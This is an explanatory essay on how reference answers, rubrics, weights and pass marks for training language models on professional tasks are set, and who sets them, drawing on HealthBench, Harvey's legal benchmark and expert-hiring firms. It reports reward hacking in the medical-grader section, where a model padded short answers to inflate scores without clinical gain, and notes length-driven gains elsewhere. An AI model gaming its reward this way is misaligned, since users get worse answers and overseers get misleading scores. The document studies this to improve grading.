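# Who should set the reference answers and grading standards for AI models trained on professional tasks

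## How do reference answers and grading standards become a reward?

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, on medical, legal, financial and other professional work by scoring the models' answers. Sometimes they compare a model's answer with a reference answer, which they treat as correct. For tasks with no single right answer, such as a letter of advice to a client, they more often use a rubric, a list of written criteria for one task, each with a weight. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubric to educational measurement, where it is meant to turn an unspoken sense of quality into items that different markers can check in the same way. A grading standard consists of the reference answer or rubric, the weights, the pass mark (the lowest acceptable score) and the instructions to graders.

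Training pushes a model towards whatever scores well under the grading standard, so the people who write the standard shape how the model handles a patient's symptoms or a tenant's legal problem. Developers, professional bodies, clients, regulators and the public can all claim some right to write it. Weighing those claims first requires knowing what people decide when they write a standard.

### From a score to a changed model

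In reinforcement fine-tuning, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the model's answers, and the training program makes higher-scoring answers more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the older alternative, the model learns to reproduce fixed example answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the documentation for a commercial service the company is winding down, describes the training loop. The program takes a task from a dataset, has the model write several answers, sends each one to the grader, adjusts the model based on the scores and moves on to the next task. OpenAI advises customers to start with several dozen to a few hundred tasks.

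The reward is the number the grader returns, usually between 0 and 1. The model does not normally receive the reference answer or the rubric during training, so whatever an expert put into them affects the model only through the reward.

A widely used version of the method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others that the model wrote for the same task. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, drew 16 answers per task; *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used eight. The program subtracts the group's average from each reward and, in the usual form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, so the last answer becomes more likely, the first less likely, and the middle two don't push the model either way. OpenAI, describing its own service, says that high-scoring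 answers become more likely but doesn't mention a group average.

GRPO scores each answer only relative to other answers to the same question, so a mediocre answer gains if the others were worse, and an excellent one gains nothing if all were equally excellent. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) concludes that rewards must differ whenever answers differ in quality. OpenAI similarly warns its customers that the method cannot help a model that always scores at the minimum or always at the maximum.

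### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader in OpenAI's *Graders* returns 1 if the answer is identical to the reference answer (or contains it, depending on the setting) and 0 otherwise. This suits yes-or-no questions, but it gives 0 to "gallstone ileus" when the reference answer is "gall stone ileus".

A text-similarity grader softens this by measuring how much wording an answer shares with the reference. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a worked example for developers, applies one to a medical task in which the model reads a short patient case and names the most likely outcome in one phrase. The first grader weighted similarity at 0.85 and exact match at 0.15. "Gallstone ileus" now earned 0.82. "Hypopituitarism" earned 0.48 where the reference answer was "pituitary adenoma", while "acute rheumatic fever" earned 0.22 where it was "postinfectious glomerulonephritis".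 Neither of these last two answers matches its reference, and the difference between their scores comes from shared letters. The reward stagnated in a first experiment with this grader.

A program can grade any requirement that a developer can express in code. In OpenAI's service, the program is a short piece of Python that takes the model's answer and the reference answer and returns a number. It could check, for instance, whether the figures in a tax return add up. For open-ended answers, OpenAI recommends a model judge, a second language model that reads the answer alongside written instructions and returns a score.

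A developer can also combine graders in a formula. One of OpenAI's examples trains a model to answer questions about a company's security policy. Half of the reward depends on whether the model's verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") exactly matches the reference answer, and half on a model judge's score for the explanation. An answer with the wrong verdict and a perfect explanation earns 0.5, as does one with the right verdict and a worthless explanation, though a compliance officer might not consider them equally good.

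The medical guide also moved on to a model judge. OpenAI's first instructions had GPT-4.1 add up points: 0.35 for a clinical synonym, 0.35 for a disease of the same family, 0.15 for exact wording, 0.15 for partly overlapping terms, and 0.10 off for something unrelated. The model in training then padded its one-phrase answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans, and its scores rose by as much as 20 to 30 percentage points with no gain in clinical accuracy. This is reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting flaws in the standard. The rewritten instructions gave clinical closeness 90% of the weight and wording 10%.

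The new version gives "beta-thalassemia minor" a score of 0.488 when the reference answer is "beta-thalassemia major", even though, according to the instructions, the major form makes patients dependent on transfusions and the minor form is largely benign. Partial credit has a technical purpose, since OpenAI advises using a smooth score instead of pass-or-fail so that the training program can detect small improvements. Whether confusing the two diseases deserves nearly half marks is still a question for a haematologist. Other details look less deliberate and leave GPT-4.1 to resolve ambiguities each time it grades. The instructions list "left" as both a benign modifier and a critical one, and under the formula an answer that puts a disease on the wrong side of the body would still earn about 0.8. The deduction for a missing critical word is also optional. The worked example in the instructions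 scores "pancreatitis" against "acute pancreatitis" at 0.843 without the deduction, but the score would be 0.793 with it.

After training under this standard, the model averaged about 0.72 on 100 test cases, up from about 0.67 before training. The same grader used in training gave both scores, so they are evidence that the model got better at meeting this standard, which is weaker than evidence that a clinician would prefer its answers.

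### The rubric formula and the price of a mistake

A rubric yields a reward by simple arithmetic. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program computes

reward = points of the criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points

A penalty is a criterion with negative points, so it lowers the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents this as the standard form, with the addition that results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. Gunjal and colleagues point out that matching a single reference answer is the special case in which a rubric has only one criterion.

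Take a tenant who asks what to do about an eviction notice. An invented rubric gives 10 points for stating the deadline for a reply to the court, 5 for explaining the possible defences and 3 for listing the documents to bring. It takes points off for citing a law that does not apply where the tenant lives. Answer A states the deadline and nothing else. Answer B covers all three items but cites an inapplicable law. A earns 10 of 18 points, or 0.56, whatever the penalty. B's reward depends on it:

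| Penalty for the wrong law | Reward for A | Reward for B | Answer that becomes more likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 0.56 | 0.72 | B |
| 8 points | 0.56 | 0.56 | neither |
| 10 points | 0.56 | 0.44 | A |

The two answers are the same in every row, so whoever sets the penalty decides what the model learns. With a penalty of 5, it learns to be thorough even if that means including a wrong citation, and with a penalty of 10, it learns to keep to the deadline. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about which lesson is better, because B tells the tenant about defences that A omits but may also lead the tenant to rely on a law that gives no protection. With a penalty of exactly 8, the answers tie and the model learns nothing from comparing them, though any lawyer could tell them apart.

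In a group of two, the size of B's lead doesn't matter. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a penalty of 7 pushes the model towards B just as hard as a penalty of 1 would. The penalty needed to push the model away from B depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose the group also contains an answer C, which states the deadline, explains the defences, cites no law and scores 15 points. B now beats the average only if it scores more than 12.5 points, so any penalty above 5.5 pushes the model away from it. Whoever sets a penalty cannot fully predict its effect, because the effect depends on the answers the model produces during training.

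The floor at zero also means that once an answer's total falls to zero, further errors don't lower its score. With a penalty of 8, an answer that lists the documents but cites the wrong law totals minus 5 and is scored 0, the same as a blank page.

Gunjal and colleagues use a slightly different formula. They word criteria about mistakes positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and divide by the sum of all the weights. In the tenant example, A and B still tie when the criterion for citing no wrong law is worth 8 points, but a blank answer now gets those 8 of 26 points, or 0.31. The researchers assigned their weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. One important point and one optional point therefore outweigh one pitfall, by 1.0 to 0.9, but the pitfall would outweigh them if its weight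 were 1.1.

But changing weights can also have little effect. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics, then repeated the training after a language model had raised the weights of all criteria about things to avoid. With the higher weights, a stronger model preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 8.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% under the original weights. The answers were still nearly four times as long as before training.

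A likely reason is that the rubrics contained few penalties. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something and only 8.6% for avoiding something. They observe that a rubric can list the facts an answer should include, but can hardly list all the ways an answer might mislead. A weight can only penalize a mistake that somebody has written into the rubric. Somebody had written one into the rubric in the tenant example, and the two answers differed on exactly that point.

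### Six decisions

The tenant example isolates one decision, how to weight a criterion. A grading standard involves five others, and different people can make each of them. The medical guide shows all six in a single small project, with nearly all of the human choices in the hands of its authors:

| Decision | How OpenAI's medical guide settled it |
| --- | --- |
| Which tasks count | Cases from a public dataset that open with the patient's age; the authors drew 100 at random for training |
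| What the reference answer or criteria are | The dataset's own answers, which the authors took on trust |
| How criteria are weighted | 0.90 for clinical closeness and 0.10 for wording, after revision |
| Where the pass mark lies | A threshold of 0.75 in the grader's settings |
| Who applies the standard | GPT-4.1, as model judge |
| Who may revise it | The authors, who worked through drafts with another OpenAI model, o3 |

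The choice of tasks comes before any grading and is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends reinforcement fine-tuning for turning instructions into working code, pulling facts into a clean format and applying complex rules. OpenAI's main documentation says customers should consider revising or reframing a task if conscientious experts working independently do not reach the same answer. This is sensible engineering, but it also means that professional questions that experts disagree on tend to be left out of the training set or included only after someone has made them less contentious.

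Writing the criteria is a separate task from deciding how to weight and combine them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the wording of every medical criterion and changed only how they were combined, so that a group of criteria counted only if the answer met all of them. That change alone recovered a third of the quality, as measured on physicians' criteria, that the model had lost when trained on a simple sum. The weights also don't have to stay under a person's control. In *MetaRubric* (2026), they can change during training, and the program recalculates the scale of the score when they do.

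Training requires only a way to tell which answers are better, not a pass mark, but some designers add one anyway. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the entire reward to zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on a single essential criterion or only partly satisfies two of them. Under such a rule, the choice of which criteria are essential matters more than most of the weights. OpenAI also uses pass marks to decide whether a model can be released. It lets customers write their own graders, but it tests every finished model against preset thresholds in 13 safety categories and blocks the model if too many examples in a category fail.

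A model judge needs to be checked against someone's judgment. OpenAI recommends confirming that the judge ranks answers in the same order as human experts. The medical guide gives the same advice for production use, but its demonstration used o3 in place of the experts. Ryu and colleagues, also working on medicine, chose their training grader without clinicians, by its correlation with the majority view of three leading models. The best candidate's correlation averaged 0.714 over five kinds of judgment, but was only 0.534 on whether a sentence in an answer was necessary.

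The right to revise affects the other five decisions. Even if a physician wrote every criterion, someone who can alter the weights halfway through a training run, or reword an instruction after seeing the scores, can change what the model learns from those criteria.

### Measuring agreement

OpenAI advises that experts should agree but gives no figure for how much agreement is enough. Three measures of agreement are in common use, and one example can illustrate them all. Two lawyers each grade the same 100 answers as pass or fail. They both pass 70, both fail 10, and disagree on the other 20, with each lawyer passing 10 that the other fails.

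Raw agreement is the share of answers on which they gave the same verdict, here 80%. This sounds high, but each lawyer passed 80 answers out of 100, and two people who passed 80% at random without reading anything would also agree often. They would both pass 64 answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail 4 (0.2 × 0.2), for an agreement of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders got beyond chance, as a fraction of how far they could have got:

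kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The same raw agreement can give quite different kappas. If the lawyers had both passed 40 answers, both failed 40 and again split evenly on the other 20, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. A low kappa may therefore be partly due to nearly all the answers passing, so it is best read alongside the raw agreement.

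The intraclass correlation (ICC) is more useful for scores on a scale, or for more than two graders. It gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from a given source, usually differences between the answers. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0 in the same example, the variance of each lawyer's scores is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The covariance between the two lawyers' scores is 0.70 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.06. The ICC is the covariance divided by the variance, or 0.375 (the usual small-sample formulas differ slightly). So 37.5% of the variation reflects differences between answers that both lawyers recognized, and the rest is disagreement. Kappa equals the ICC here because the two lawyers passed the same number of answers.

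These figures don't show what caused the disagreement. A vague criterion, careless grading and a difference of opinion within the profession can each produce a kappa of 0.375, and these causes need different remedies.

The effect of disagreement also depends on whether graders differ in severity or in how they rank answers. Suppose one lawyer marks every answer ten points lower than the other on a scale of 100. Some forms of the ICC ignore this difference, and others count it as disagreement. With a pass mark, ten points can turn a pass into a fail. The difference has almost no effect on GRPO if one grader scores the whole group, because lowering every reward by the same amount lowers the average equally and leaves each answer's distance from it unchanged. Disagreement about which answer is better does not cancel out in this way. In the example, 20 of the 100 answers earn 1 from one lawyer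 and 0 from the other, and the choice of grader can determine whether training makes those answers more or less likely.

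## Who writes and controls the standards now?

Companies usually publish more about the rubrics in their benchmarks, which test finished models, than about the rubrics they train on. A benchmark rubric has the same parts as a training rubric and can be used unchanged as a reward, so the published cases are a fair guide to who decides what in training rubrics. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, is a well-known medical case.

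### What HealthBench's physicians decided

OpenAI had 262 physicians write rubrics for the conversations in HealthBench. They produced 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares HealthBench with its own Chinese benchmark. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across conversations, including one on referring emergencies.

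*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. Of the 41,180 criteria applied, 85% were each specific to a single conversation and 15% were consensus criteria. About 30% of all the criteria described content to avoid.

Physicians have also reviewed the consensus criteria by using them to grade 29,511 model responses. HealthBench includes a file of the resulting 60,896 grades, about two per response, though *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) finds that 81.8% of the variance in physicians' verdicts comes from neither the individual physician nor the criterion. Because the file covers only the consensus criteria, it cannot show whether a second physician would have agreed with the first on the other 85% of criteria.

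The physicians decided what a good answer contains, but they mostly did not choose the questions. Models generated most of the conversations, some of which started from search queries or from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out bad answers), so patients had not worded most of the questions. OpenAI also set the scoring formula, the usual sum of points and penalties, with no minimum score. The grader is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and OpenAI later checked its grades against physicians' grades.

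*GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark, objects that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a transparent rationale for putting one above another or a formal link to the ranking of medical evidence. It proposes a program that derives criteria from clinical guidelines. That would shift the decision from HealthBench's 262 physicians to the committees that write the guidelines and, in part, to the program that interprets them. It would also leave little basis for criteria where no guideline exists.

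Anyone who downloads a published rubric can revise it. For one analysis, *Does the Citation Matter?* used a keyword search to remove the emergency-referral criterion and every other criterion about seeking care. Such a change affects only the results of whoever makes it. The official scoring can change too. A later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases with physicians' rubrics, and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports its scores with an adjustment for length, as the benchmark's own procedure requires. A long answer can therefore score lower than it would under a plain sum of points, even if no physician has changed a criterion.

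### A benchmark with documented reviewers

Zheng and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba had 141 physicians build 2,500 cases, either from scratch or from real cases with the patients' identities removed. Each case has exactly 30 criteria. The physicians could draw on a bank of 73 general criteria, one of which ranks Chinese guidelines first, East Asian ones second, and global ones last. Physicians in Shanghai and Boston could therefore write different rubrics for the same patient without either making a mistake.

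Model performance had some influence on which cases the team kept. Physicians graded answers by DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the team excluded cases with a combined score above 50%. This keeps the test difficult but removes work that models already do fairly well, which may include much of what patients ask about every day.

According to the same account, senior physicians could overrule the case writers in the largest of three groups. There, 100 attending physicians wrote about 1,800 cases, and 19 chief and associate chief physicians reviewed them. The reviewers looked closely at 10% to 30% of each writer's cases, depending on the quality of that writer's earlier work. A case could go back for revision up to three times before the team dropped it. Another group checked the content of about 80% of its submissions, so how closely a criterion was checked depends on which group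 produced it.

All 30 criteria carry equal weight, which Zheng and colleagues concede fails to capture how severe different errors are. They set their threshold at 10 criteria because physicians who answered 285 of the cases met 10.19 on average, or about a third. Eleven leading models met between 39.6% and 52.1% when GPT-5.1 did the grading. The two results are only loosely comparable because physicians graded the physicians' answers, and most physicians in the pool were residents, who are still in training. Still, the results suggest that the physician-written rubrics call for fuller answers than physicians themselves write, and that a model trained on them would learn to give those fuller answers.

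### Experts for hire

AI developers also buy criteria and grades from companies that recruit experts. Mercor, one of the largest, works with tens of thousands of experts, Gold reported for CNN in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*. The financial data company PitchBook values the industry at $17 billion or more. Mercor's competitors include Surge AI, Handshake, Micro1 and Scale AI, in which Meta invested $14 billion in 2025.

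Gold interviewed Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. Chiao builds tasks from situations in her own practice and asks questions both as a patient would and as a doctor would. When an answer strikes her as misleading, alarmist or unsafe, she writes what would make it acceptable. Mercor's experts grade answers with rubrics they write after consulting others in their field. A single contractor can therefore help choose the tasks, write the criteria and apply them, while an examining body might assign these jobs to different people. Calling an answer "alarmist" also requires judging how much worry a patient should bear for the sake of safety, and another emergency physician might judge that differently.

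Which professions get this attention depends on demand. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told CNN that software engineers are the most sought after, followed by experts in finance, medicine and law. He also described hiring comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write rubrics for jokes. People disagree about what is funny, and Foody's solution is to find experts who know how humour varies from place to place. That helps where taste differs by place, but it doesn't settle whose taste should count when people in the same place disagree.

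The pay varies widely. Mercor's jobs average $105 an hour, and a psychiatry expert can earn up to $350 for designing clinical scenarios and checking answers against evidence-based standards, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. Generalists, who review AI search results for errors, earn $50. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, gives rates of up to $400 for a civil rights attorney and $120 for a software engineer. Mercor pays more than $1 million a day, which would buy roughly 9,500 hours of work at its average rate.

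The Alibaba benchmark seems to have cost far less. Its physicians spent 8 to 16 hours on each case, or about 29,600 hours in total, and building the benchmark cost on the order of 1.6 million yuan. That is about 54 yuan an hour, less than a tenth of Mercor's average, and counting the reviewers' time would lower it further. Zheng and colleagues give the total cost only as an order of magnitude, so the hourly figure could be far off.

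Experts also choose whether to do this work. Chiao wanted to make sure that what patients get from AI is accurate and safe. Brett Brosseit, a Florida lawyer who trains models through Handshake, told CBS News that learning how AI works would help him as his profession changes. Both are good reasons, but physicians and lawyers who think AI should not give medical or legal advice will presumably not apply, so the rubrics will lack their view of what a safe answer looks like.

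Workers have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and job postings typically do not name the AI developer, so a medical society would have trouble finding out who wrote the psychiatric criteria for a particular chatbot. Neither Gold nor CBS News describes what happens when a reviewer rejects an expert's criterion, or whether a developer can change the weights after the work is delivered, and the people best placed to describe such disputes have signed the agreements.

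*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Scale AI researchers, describes some of the rules their rubric writers follow. For a dataset of problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, each criterion had to be objective, self-contained and limited to testing one thing, and the criteria together had to cover the task without overlapping. These rules make grading easier, but they would also make it hard to include a criterion such as "the tone suits a frightened patient", which a nurse might consider essential. The company that sets the format therefore has some control over the content, even if experts write all the criteria.

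### Harvey's benchmark and the large law firm

In May 2026 Harvey, a legal AI company valued at $11 billion, released a benchmark with 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law and more than 75,000 grading criteria. Each task gives a model a short instruction, like one from a partner to an associate, and a folder of documents. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task about a fictional $458 million acquisition. The model must find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria for nine legal issues hidden in the documents.

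Mercor's *Harvey LAB* reports that practicing lawyers broke real client matters into tasks and then wrote the rubrics. It puts the benchmark's later size at 1,749 tasks and over 100,000 criteria. Harvey also built a program that generates documents and scenarios to produce tasks faster. In its announcement, Harvey doesn't say how many lawyers wrote criteria or how they dealt with disagreements.

Harvey's most consequential decision is the pass mark, because a model completes a task only if it meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, since a missed risk could change the economics of the deal. This is a good argument about missed risks, but the criteria also cover formatting. A memo can therefore fail for a formatting error just as it can for overlooking a contract, so the criteria's weights no longer matter.

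The rule is also stricter than it may seem. A model with a 99% chance of meeting each of the 57 criteria, independently of the others, would complete the task 56% of the time, and a model with a 95% chance would complete it only about 5% of the time. Grading mistakes compound in the same way, so a model judge that wrongly failed 1% of criteria would reject 44% of perfect memos. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes these figures too pessimistic, but small error rates on each criterion still compound into larger ones for the whole task.

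Harvey also intends the criteria to be used for training, and suggests giving each one its own reward. All-pass grading would work badly in training because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. A developer who trains on these rubrics will therefore probably give partial credit, which Harvey rejects for testing. The developer would still use the lawyers' criteria, but would decide how much each one counts.

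In LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), the lawyer and journalist Bob Ambrogi points out that a company selling legal AI has made these choices about what good legal work looks like, though he doesn't think this makes the benchmark unreliable. Harvey has published the tasks and invited lawyers to audit the rubrics and add to them, which is more than Mercor's clients have done with the rubrics they buy. But Ambrogi also cites the blogger Houfu Ang, who argues that well-funded legal vendors maintain their open-source projects almost entirely with their own staff, and that virtually none of these projects attract lasting contributions from outside. Harvey's invitation will make little difference if nobody outside the company has time to contribute.

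The tasks also reflect Harvey's customers, since they come from work that partners at large firms delegate, and the rubrics are meant to reflect what a partner or client would check. A tenant facing eviction reads a lawyer's letter quite differently from how a board reads a deal memo, so the same rubrics may not suit both. *LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) also objects that pass-or-fail rubrics such as Harvey's depend on the assumption that experts agree on what is correct, when much legal work is better or worse rather than right or wrong, and experts may reasonably disagree about how good it is.

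The three benchmarks divide the six decisions as follows:

| Decision | HealthBench | ClinConsensus | Harvey's benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which tasks count | Conversations, mostly from models | Physicians' cases, minus those that models handled well | Associates' tasks from real client matters |
| What the criteria are | 262 physicians wrote them | 141 physicians wrote and reviewed them | Practicing lawyers wrote them |
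| How criteria are weighted | Plus and minus points | All equal | One failure outweighs everything else |
| Where the pass mark lies | No minimum | 10 of 30, from physicians' own answers | Every criterion |
| Who applies the standard | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1, plus a smaller model trained on physicians' grades | A model judge |
| Who may revise it | OpenAI | The Alibaba team | Harvey, with outside contributions invited |

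Domain experts control the criteria in all three cases. Companies control nearly everything else, and models do the grading.

### Customers lose a way to set the reward

Until this year, a hospital or law firm that disagreed with OpenAI's idea of a good answer could write its own grader and use it to train one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI is closing this service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026, it closed fine-tuning to organizations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

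Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are built on. OpenAI plans to shut down o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and its fine-tuned version on 23 October 2026, and recommends GPT-5.4 mini as a replacement. The replacement will not have been trained with a customer's grader. After January, the customer can still use its rubric to test the new model, or include the criteria in the instructions it sends with each question, but it can no longer use OpenAI's service to train a model on them.

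It is hard to judge how much control customers are losing. OpenAI had already trained the underlying models to its own standards, and it ran its own safety tests on the models customers produced. Customers can also train an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, as the researchers at Scale AI did with one of Alibaba's Qwen models, using the same kind of rubric reward. But this takes engineers and computing power that a legal aid office or a small clinic is unlikely to have, and a customer who uses Qwen still inherits whatever standards Alibaba used before releasing it. The closure matters most to organizations that had professional judgment to contribute but no machine learning staff.

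### Models as authors

Each case takes eight to sixteen hours of a physician's time, which is a strong incentive to have a model write the rubric. In their survey of the field, Chen and colleagues describe a shift from standards people impose on a model to standards the model generates for itself. In Gunjal and colleagues' work on rubric rewards, for example, a model wrote each rubric from the question and a reference answer.

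Rezaei and colleagues kept human-written rubrics but let a model add to them during training. At each step, another model, o3-mini, compares pairs of answers from the model in training and an earlier version of it. It turns differences that the rubric does not yet cover into new weighted criteria. Eight comparisons yield about eight new criteria per question, not counting duplicates. The experts' rubrics had 18 criteria on average, so the additions make up nearly a third of the enlarged rubric.

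The idea is to catch problems that the rubric's authors did not foresee, such as irrelevant remarks after a correct statement that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. The researchers trained a small Qwen model in several ways. They measured it on AlpacaEval, a general test in which a model judge compares its answers with another model's, and on a separate set of science and mathematics questions with experts' rubrics:

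| Rubrics used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Score on experts' rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 33.6 |
| Written by a model | 39.5% | 28.2% | 37.1 |
| Written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% | 39.2 |
| Written by people, with additions by a model | 55.0% | 30.4% | 41.5 |

The additions helped on every measure, but correcting for length removes most of the gain in win rate. With human rubrics alone, the corrected rate did not improve, which suggests that the model had mainly learned to write more. The last column is better evidence, since people wrote those rubrics and o3-mini added nothing to them. In that column, human rubrics scored 2.1 points higher than model-written ones, and the additions raised the score by another 2.3.

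The procedure has no step where an expert approves a new criterion before it affects the reward. One example from Rezaei and colleagues requires that an answer "avoids any process that can't be reproduced without modern technology". This may have suited the question it came from, but it would be absurd as a general rule for chemistry.

In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), Fu and colleagues use a language model instead of people to write the grading criteria. The model writes three to seven criteria in each of five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. It weights each criterion from 1 to 3. The program then pools the criteria and deletes exact duplicates but keeps conflicting ones, so if a "user" criterion favours a short answer and an "expert" criterion favours a complete one, both count towards the reward.

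In one example, someone asks for an analysis of every company listed on NASDAQ. A rubric from a single generic prompt rewards listing them all, while the five-role rubric rewards acknowledging that the request is impractical and proposing a narrower scope, as a competent analyst would.

Fu and colleagues used such rubrics to train a small model on 2,000 ordinary chatbot questions. Its score on a difficult part of HealthBench rose from 25.6 to 32.1, while the best rubrics from a single role raised it to 28.7. Asking for more criteria did not explain the advantage. In a separate test of how well rubrics pick the better of several answers, the five roles together reached 55.1% accuracy on the JudgeBench benchmark, compared with 45.1% for running the generic prompt five times. The "domain expert" alone got 44.5% there and the "user" 36.2%. On another benchmark, RewardBench-2, the "user" did slightly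 better than the "expert", 34.4% to 33.0%.

These results show that varied prompts produce broader rubrics, but not that patients or clients had any say. The "user" is the same model under different instructions, and the researchers chose the five roles in advance for every question. A real patient might care about something that none of the roles would cover, such as whether the advice can be followed on a night shift. The HealthBench result is an outside check, but only against physicians' criteria, so it doesn't test whether the simulated user resembles a real one.

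The remaining difficulty is choosing among the criteria a model writes. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write criteria for due diligence tasks from Harvey's benchmark without seeing the lawyers' rubrics. They developed the method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others. Their program searched the documents in several ways, such as clause by clause or by following one company's name through every file. It produced between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per task, which together covered 87.6% of the lawyers' 58 to 73 criteria. The right 60 candidates would have matched that coverage, but the 60 that the program ranked highest covered only 34.9%.

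This is weaker evidence that models choose badly than it first appears, because a simple ranking program made the choice, not a model. The program ranked each candidate by how closely its wording resembled that of its five nearest neighbours, which favours points that come up repeatedly and would rank a rare but vital criterion low. The researchers also had a model prune the list, which made the rubric worse than no pruning, lowering a combined measure of coverage and precision by 0.098. That is more direct evidence, but both results come from only four test tasks, and in both GPT-5.6 Sol itself decided whether its criteria matched the lawyers', with no human check.

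If the finding holds, models could take over much of the drafting, and a lawyer's time would be better spent choosing which 60 of some 400 plausible criteria to include. But the lawyers' rubrics are also a selection. If a model includes a criterion that they left out, it counts as a wasted place among the model's 60, even if a partner at another firm would have insisted on it.

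## How far do qualified experts agree on what a good answer is?

The more competent lawyers differ in the rubrics they write and how they apply them, the more what the model learns depends on which lawyer a company hires. Researchers have studied agreement among experts mainly by giving several of them the same answers and the same criteria and comparing their verdicts. In medicine, mental health, law and finance, experts usually agree more often than they would by chance but well short of always, and researchers explain the disagreement in different ways.

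### Why physicians split

HealthBench includes a file of 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts by 186 physicians on its consensus criteria. Each item they judged pairs one response with one criterion. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, by Satya Borgohain and Roy Mariathas, the physicians split on 22.5% of the items. About 77% of items passed, so two physicians who passed items at random at that rate would split about 35% of the time. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.37, similar to that of the two lawyers in the earlier example.

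Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variance in the verdicts, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Differences between physicians accounted for another 2.4%, leaving the 81.8% mentioned earlier.

The 81.8% remainder includes more than disagreement, because the statistical model has no term for the response itself. When both physicians pass a good response and both fail a bad one, that variation also ends up in the remainder. Pairs of graders split on 22% of yes-or-no items, and disagreement contributes half of that, or 0.11, to a total variance of 0.18. By this rough calculation, disagreement accounts for about 60% of the variance, and differences between responses that both physicians recognized account for a little over 20%.

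The 2.4% means that harsh and lenient graders account for little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlier physicians, the share of split items fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Replacing such physicians, or training everyone to be equally strict, would leave nearly all the disagreement, because a physician who is stricter than a colleague on one response is often more lenient on the next. Matching physicians to cases in their own specialty also made no detectable difference, although the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases he or she graded.

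Better wording might not help much either, at least for general criteria like these. The criterion explains 15.8% of the variation in whether a response passes, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree about it, depending on the measure.

Physicians disagree more about borderline responses than about clearly good or bad ones. They split on 38.5% of items where the response had a pass rate below one half, and on 1.9% where nearly every verdict was a pass. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because the researchers measured quality by the physicians' own verdicts, so a response that splits two physicians automatically looks borderline. The effect shrank when the researchers measured quality without the verdicts being compared, but quality still explained 3.0% of the variation in disagreement.

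Requiring a yes-or-no verdict probably makes disagreement worse. Suppose a criterion requires a response to recommend urgent care, and the response says to see a doctor "soon". Two physicians could hold almost identical views of that advice and still give opposite verdicts. Training is likely to produce many such cases, because the answers that GRPO compares are often close in quality.

Missing information has a clearer effect. Separately from the grading, physicians had tagged some of HealthBench's prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of items where the prompt contained none, and on 13.4% where medicine has no settled answer. They disagreed on 28.0% where the prompt was ambiguous or left out information the physician needed. The odds of disagreement (disagreements divided by agreements) are 0.39 in this last group and 0.15 where there was no uncertainty,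 which gives the 2.55-fold increase that Borgohain and Mariathas report.

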